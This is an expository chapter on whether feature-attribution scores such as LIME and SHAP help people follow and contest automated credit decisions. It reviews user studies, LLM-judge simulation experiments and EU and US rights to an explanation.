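Feature scores can be useful even when they don't give the model's reasons. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that LIME and SHAP sometimes let developers and researchers check whether a classifier's decisions are morally or socially acceptable. Baum and colleagues describe such a check. If the software gives great weight to April's college, hobbies and postcode, Herbert may notice that the college is historically Black and that the postcode belongs to a mainly Black neighbourhood. He still doesn't know whether the software discriminates, but he knows what to test and can compare its ratings of otherwise similar candidates.

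In Ruth's case, such evidence can rule out some reasons but not identify the right one. If an auditor finds that the missing payslips had a large effect on her decision, this counts against the idea that she looked only at the applicant's debts. But she may have thought that he had lost his job, that he was hiding a pay cut, or that people with untidy papers are unreliable. All three explanations predict the same score. The auditor could test the first by adding a letter from the employer that confirms his job but not his pay. If Ruth then approves the loan, that explanation becomes more likely than the other two, and if she still refuses, it becomes less likely.

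The reasons behind a credit model's decisions may be those of the people who chose its inputs, its target and its pass mark. The scores can provide evidence against what those people say. If a bank claims that its model ignores postcodes, a nonzero postcode score from exact SHAP with the independent rule refutes the claim, but a score of zero would not confirm it, because effects can cancel. If the bank admits to using postcodes and says it does so because house prices affect what it can recover after a default, the score is equally consistent with that reason and with a wish to avoid lending in certain neighbourhoods.

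## Whether people can follow a decision from the scores

A refused loan applicant usually has to work out what the lender's model did from a list of scores alone, whereas an auditor can also test the model. Researchers study how well people can do this by asking them to predict a model's outputs with and without an explanation. This measures *simulatability*, and there are two common tests. In *forward simulation*, people study some explained cases and then predict the output for a new one. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see one case with its output and explanation, then predict the output after someone changes the input.

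The formula risk = debt² × term shows how the second kind of test can go wrong. Our applicant owes $20,000, wants five years to repay and has a risk of 20, and the lender accepts any risk up to 10. If the baseline is someone who owes $10,000 and wants one year, the Shapley values are 9 for debt and 10 for term. A sensible reader asked about a two-year loan might spread the 10 points for term evenly over the four years' difference, subtract 7.5 points for the three years removed, and predict a risk of 12.5 and another refusal. The risk would actually be 2² × 2 = 8, so the lender would accept.

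Asking people whether they like an explanation, or trust the model more after reading it, is easier than testing whether they can follow the decision, but the answers can mislead. People tend to like explanations that match what they already expected, and a good explanation of a bad model should make them trust it less. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that only 11% included a user study. In their survey of people who had used explanation methods, 44.1% said they had difficulty explaining the results to end users.

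### Predicting a model's answers

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran the first simulation tests that isolated the effect of the explanations. Some earlier experiments had shown people the explanation of the same case they were predicting. This can reveal the model's prediction, because LIME displays a predicted probability along with its scores.

Thirty-two undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics made 2,166 predictions about two models. One model judged whether a film review was positive, and the other judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 cases with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the new cases again. The model was wrong on half the test cases, so students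 could not succeed by guessing the true answer.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, across both kinds of test. Before seeing explanations, students were right 62.7% of the time on reviews and 70.7% of the time on incomes.

| Explanation | Reviews | Incomes |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 (±9.6) | +11.3 (±8.8) |
| Anchor, a rule that nearly guarantees the output | +1.7 (±9.4) | +5.0 (±8.6) |
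| A similar known case | +3.7 (±9.7) | +1.7 (±10.1) |
| Steps to an input with the opposite output | −1.9 (±13.3) | +5.3 (±10.1) |
| All four together | +3.8 (±11.1) | +0.3 (±10.3) |

Only LIME on incomes produced a clear gain, and that may be due to chance. If no explanation had any effect, there would still be roughly a 13% chance that at least one of the ten results would be this strong. The margins of error are also wide enough that the other methods may have produced useful gains that went undetected. The combined explanation included LIME's scores, but people did no better on incomes with it than with no explanation, so the extra material may have hindered them.

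The scores can mislead people, as they did with one film review. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. LIME gave five words weights below 0.04 each, against a baseline of 0.91, so a reader would expect changes to those words to make little difference. When the researchers changed three of them, the model rated the review as negative. Only 7 of 13 students who had seen an explanation of some kind predicted this. Hase and Bansal conclude that better methods will have to distinguish what is sufficient for an output from what is necessary. A single weight per word can't do that, as the example of the lender with two conditions showed.

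The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME got the highest average rating on both tasks, even though it hardly helped with the reviews. On incomes, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points. That range doesn't rule out a link, but it doesn't justify using ratings in place of a prediction test.

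### Data scientists and SHAP plots

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw plots from SHAP, and the others saw plots from a generalized additive model. This kind of model adds up one curve per feature, so its plots show the terms it actually uses. Everyone had access to a tutorial.

Kaur and colleagues then asked participants what the axes meant. For plots that explained a single prediction, 5.6% of participants described the score axis accurately, 16.4% got it partly right, 23.4% more or less repeated the axis title, and 54.6% did not understand it. Many of those who did not understand it thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true labels. These figures pool both tools, so they don't show how many SHAP users misread the axis. SHAP users did worse than users of the other tool on separate multiple-choice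 questions about reading the plots, but they were explaining a different type of model, which may account for some of the gap.

The researchers rearranged the feature names for 97 of the participants so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they found the explanations about as reasonable as the other participants did and rated the model about as ready for use.

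Kaur and colleagues also watched 11 data scientists work with a dataset after planting six problems in it. For example, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age. Four of the 11 noticed something odd. Another saw the jump in the additive model's plot and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

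In the survey, people with more experience of machine learning read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 23 data scientists for *From Curiosity to Caution* and similarly found that experts approached such tools cautiously, while novices were driven by curiosity. Training therefore probably helps, but a lender can't expect applicants to have it.

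### Consumers who check a refusal

Staff of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and two academics ran the largest experiment on credit decisions, reported in *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025). They asked 8,860 UK adults each to imagine being five different loan applicants. Participants saw the applicant's details, the decision and an explanation, then had to accept or challenge the decision, earning money for correct answers.

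The researchers trained a small decision tree on credit records to make the decisions. One approval and one refusal were correct, but the other three refusals were mistakes. In one, the software had recorded a debt collection account that the applicant did not have. In another, it used only debt collection accounts and left out an income of £180,000. In the last, it did not use an income of £280,000.

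The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four explanations. The comparison group saw all the data available to the software, with its sources and the averages for past applicants, but nothing about how the software used it. A second group saw only the features that the software considered, with the importance of each and whether it helped or hurt, which is close to a list of attribution scores in simplified language. A third group got elements of both, and a fourth got those plus the exact rule. The table gives the share of correct judgements in the comparison group and each other group's difference from it in percentage points.

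| Decision | All data | Feature importance | Both | Both, plus the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refusal based on one feature only | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal that ignored a relevant feature | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |

Feature importance helped people slightly with the data error, perhaps because they had fewer entries to check, but it made them worse at spotting bad logic. Yet 78% of the people who saw it felt confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, compared with 72% of the comparison group, and 74% thought they had enough information, compared with 62%. A lender that chose an explanation by surveying its customers would have picked feature importance, despite its effect on their ability to spot bad logic.

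Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see how the software decides start checking whether it followed its logic instead of whether the logic is good. The results for the exact rule fit this well. People who were given the rule could work out the decision for any applicant, which is the most a simulation test could require, but they were the worst at challenging mistakes. So following a decision and contesting it are different skills, and an explanation that improves one may harm the other.

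Every group had an explanation of some kind, so the experiment can't show whether feature importance is better than nothing. It used only five cases, and an answer counted as a mistake if it differed from the researchers' own prediction of who would miss a payment. Participants were also judging invented people, whereas real applicants know their own finances and have more reason to object.

Belton and colleagues note that the regulator's existing rules don't deal directly with explaining AI. Its Consumer Duty does require firms to give customers what they need to make informed decisions and, where appropriate, to test whether their communications work.

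### An AI judge in place of people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers now have a language model make the predictions instead. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used this method to test explanations of three small language models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, including some questions that could not be answered from the passage. They built 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same passage. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini saw the first question, the model's answer to it and the second question, and had to predict the model's answer to the second. It then tried again with an explanation of the first answer.

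Hong and Roth computed the attributions with a faster variant of SHAP, scoring the sentences of the passage and then the words in the top sentence. They put the scores into plain words, for example by quoting a sentence and stating that the model "mainly relies on" it. The models also explained their own answers, either by justifying them afterward or by reasoning step by step before answering. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

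| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Sentence and word, rewritten by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Justification after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

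Single words were useless, and one of the paper's examples suggests why. Asked who patented a high-pressure engine in 1805, the model answered "Arthur Woolf", and the most influential word was "Arthur". The judge had already seen the answer, so the word added no information.

The gain from sentences is harder to interpret. The judge's instructions did not include the passage, so a quoted sentence also gave the judge part of the text that the model had read. If the second question was about the same sentence, the judge could look up the answer there. Hong and Roth checked for this by quoting random sentences for Llama, which added 4.5 points instead of 16.9, so the choice of sentence matters. But the most influential sentence usually contains the answer to the first question, and people who write questions about a passage may return to its most informative sentences. Some of the remaining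 12 points could therefore still come from the judge seeing part of the passage.

Other results support this. Most of the gain disappeared in the rewritten version, which paraphrased the same sentence and word. Adding the top word to the quoted sentence also lowered the gain, even though it took no information away, so the judge must have been reacting partly to the format. When Hong and Roth repeated the test for Llama with another judge, DeepSeek-R1, the sentence added only 3.9 points, while step-by-step reasoning still added 17.9. Sentences seem to have helped more than words, but how much more is unclear.

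Hong and Roth also gave the judge one model's reasoning and asked it to predict the answers of another:

| Whose reasoning the judge saw | Llama's answers | Mistral's answers | Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's | +24.0 | +16.3 | +20.1 |
| Mistral's | +19.0 | +18.4 | +21.8 |
| Qwen's | +22.8 | +17.4 | +22.3 |

The judge always predicted a model's answers best with that model's own reasoning, but the other models' reasoning helped nearly as much, adding 19.6 points on average compared with 21.5. Most of the help must therefore have come from information about the passage and the questions, which all three models shared. In one case, the judge learned from the reasoning that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, which anyone who had read the passage could have told it. The judge then dropped the founding date it had guessed for the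 Eastern office and correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer.

A gain in prediction does not prove that an explanation is faithful. Mistral's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's answers by 19 points, although it can't be a description of how Llama computed them. Even a perfect prediction only shows that someone has the right decision rule, and programs with different internal processes can share the same rule. The small gap of about two points in favour of a model's own reasoning is better evidence that the reasoning contains something specific to that model. But this could be a habit of declining to answer, for example, rather than the internal process.

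Hong and Roth also trained a smaller language model to imitate each of the three larger models, with or without their explanations as extra training material, and then tested it without showing it any explanations. Training on statements based on attributions changed its accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.2 points, while training on step-by-step reasoning added 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral. The smaller model apparently learned nothing from the attributions about how the larger one answers questions in general.

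How well an AI judge stands in for a person is an open question. An earlier paper, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), tested both on yes-or-no questions. The human part used 50 of GPT-4's answers, each with seven altered versions of the question. GPT-4's explanations of its own answers helped both people and AI judges predict what it would say. But step-by-step reasoning had no clear advantage over a justification given after the answer, and a stronger judge gained only about half as much as a weaker one because it predicted better to begin with. So the size of the gain depends on who is predicting and on the questions. Neither paper tested whether attributions help people.

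### The right to an explanation in the EU

Several jurisdictions give refused applicants a legal right to some explanation. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), someone significantly affected by a fully automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and contest the decision.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* what this phrase requires. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract that cost €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score indicating that her credit was very good. An Austrian court had already ruled that this information did not let her understand how the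 agency had arrived at its assessment.

"Equal weighting" is close to a list of identical attribution scores. Like the scores of ½ for the two conditions, it does not show whether every item has to be favourable or one is enough.

The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result, so that she could contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Dun & Bradstreet had to give this explanation even if its system was complicated. It also had to explain why the actual assessment differed from the result it had sent her.

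In the terms of the first section, "procedure and principles" sounds most like a summary of the decision rule, although the Court remarked that "logic" can cover a wide range of things. The Court does not want a complete account of the internal process, and a statement of which inputs had an influence does not seem to be enough.

The Court added that the Austrian court could accept another kind of explanation, one that tells the customer to what extent different data would have led to a different result. In such a counterfactual explanation, our lender could write, "We would have accepted you for a loan of two and a half years." The lender could not learn this from the Shapley values and would have to run the model on the changed application.

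The Court did not discuss feature attribution, but a bare list of scores would probably fall short of its standard, because different principles can produce the same scores. The scores are more useful for a narrower requirement in the judgment, that people can understand which of their data the company used. The Court's non-binding press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used" to this requirement. Even to show which data it used, a lender would do better to list the model's inputs, because a feature the model uses can still score zero.

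If a lender objects that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant can see. Austrian law had generally denied access in such cases, and the Court ruled this incompatible with the GDPR. The procedure could also matter for attribution scores, since an authority with access to the model could check them and an applicant can't.

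### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people harmed by a decision that someone made using the output of a high-risk AI system, such as one that assesses creditworthiness. Under Article 86, they can ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right. It should therefore matter most when a loan officer makes the final decision with the help of a score, since the GDPR's right targets fully automated decisions.

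It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this type to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it arguably applies already. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and a lender could reply that no credit model counts as high-risk until the postponed rules apply. Applicants probably can't rely on the article before December 2027.

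A list of scores might cover the main elements of a decision if the loan officer followed the model. But it does not describe the model's role, such as whether it rejected the application or only flagged it for a person to review. In the British experiment, only 46% of the comparison group correctly answered a question about the model's role, and the group that saw feature importance scored 5 points lower.

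### Principal reasons in the United States

US law requires less. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a refused applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. These reasons must be factors that the system actually scored, and a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. The official commentary says that disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

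The top few negative scores on a SHAP list fit this format well. For the bank's points formula, SHAP with the independent rule and the average applicant as its reference gives the same ranking as one of the methods that the commentary accepts, and the commentary also accepts any other method with substantially similar results. In a model with interactions, however, factors don't have their own points, so there is nothing to compare the ranking with. For the formula risk = debt² × term, Integrated Gradients ranks debt first and SHAP ranks the length of the loan first, and a lender could defend either as the principal reason. If the conditional rule produced a reason based on a feature the model never used, the lender could not defend that reason.

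A list of scores therefore comes closer to meeting the US duty than the European ones, mainly because the US duty only requires lenders to name the factors. A lender could meet it by telling our applicant that the principal reason was the length of the loan, without saying that two and a half years would have been short enough.
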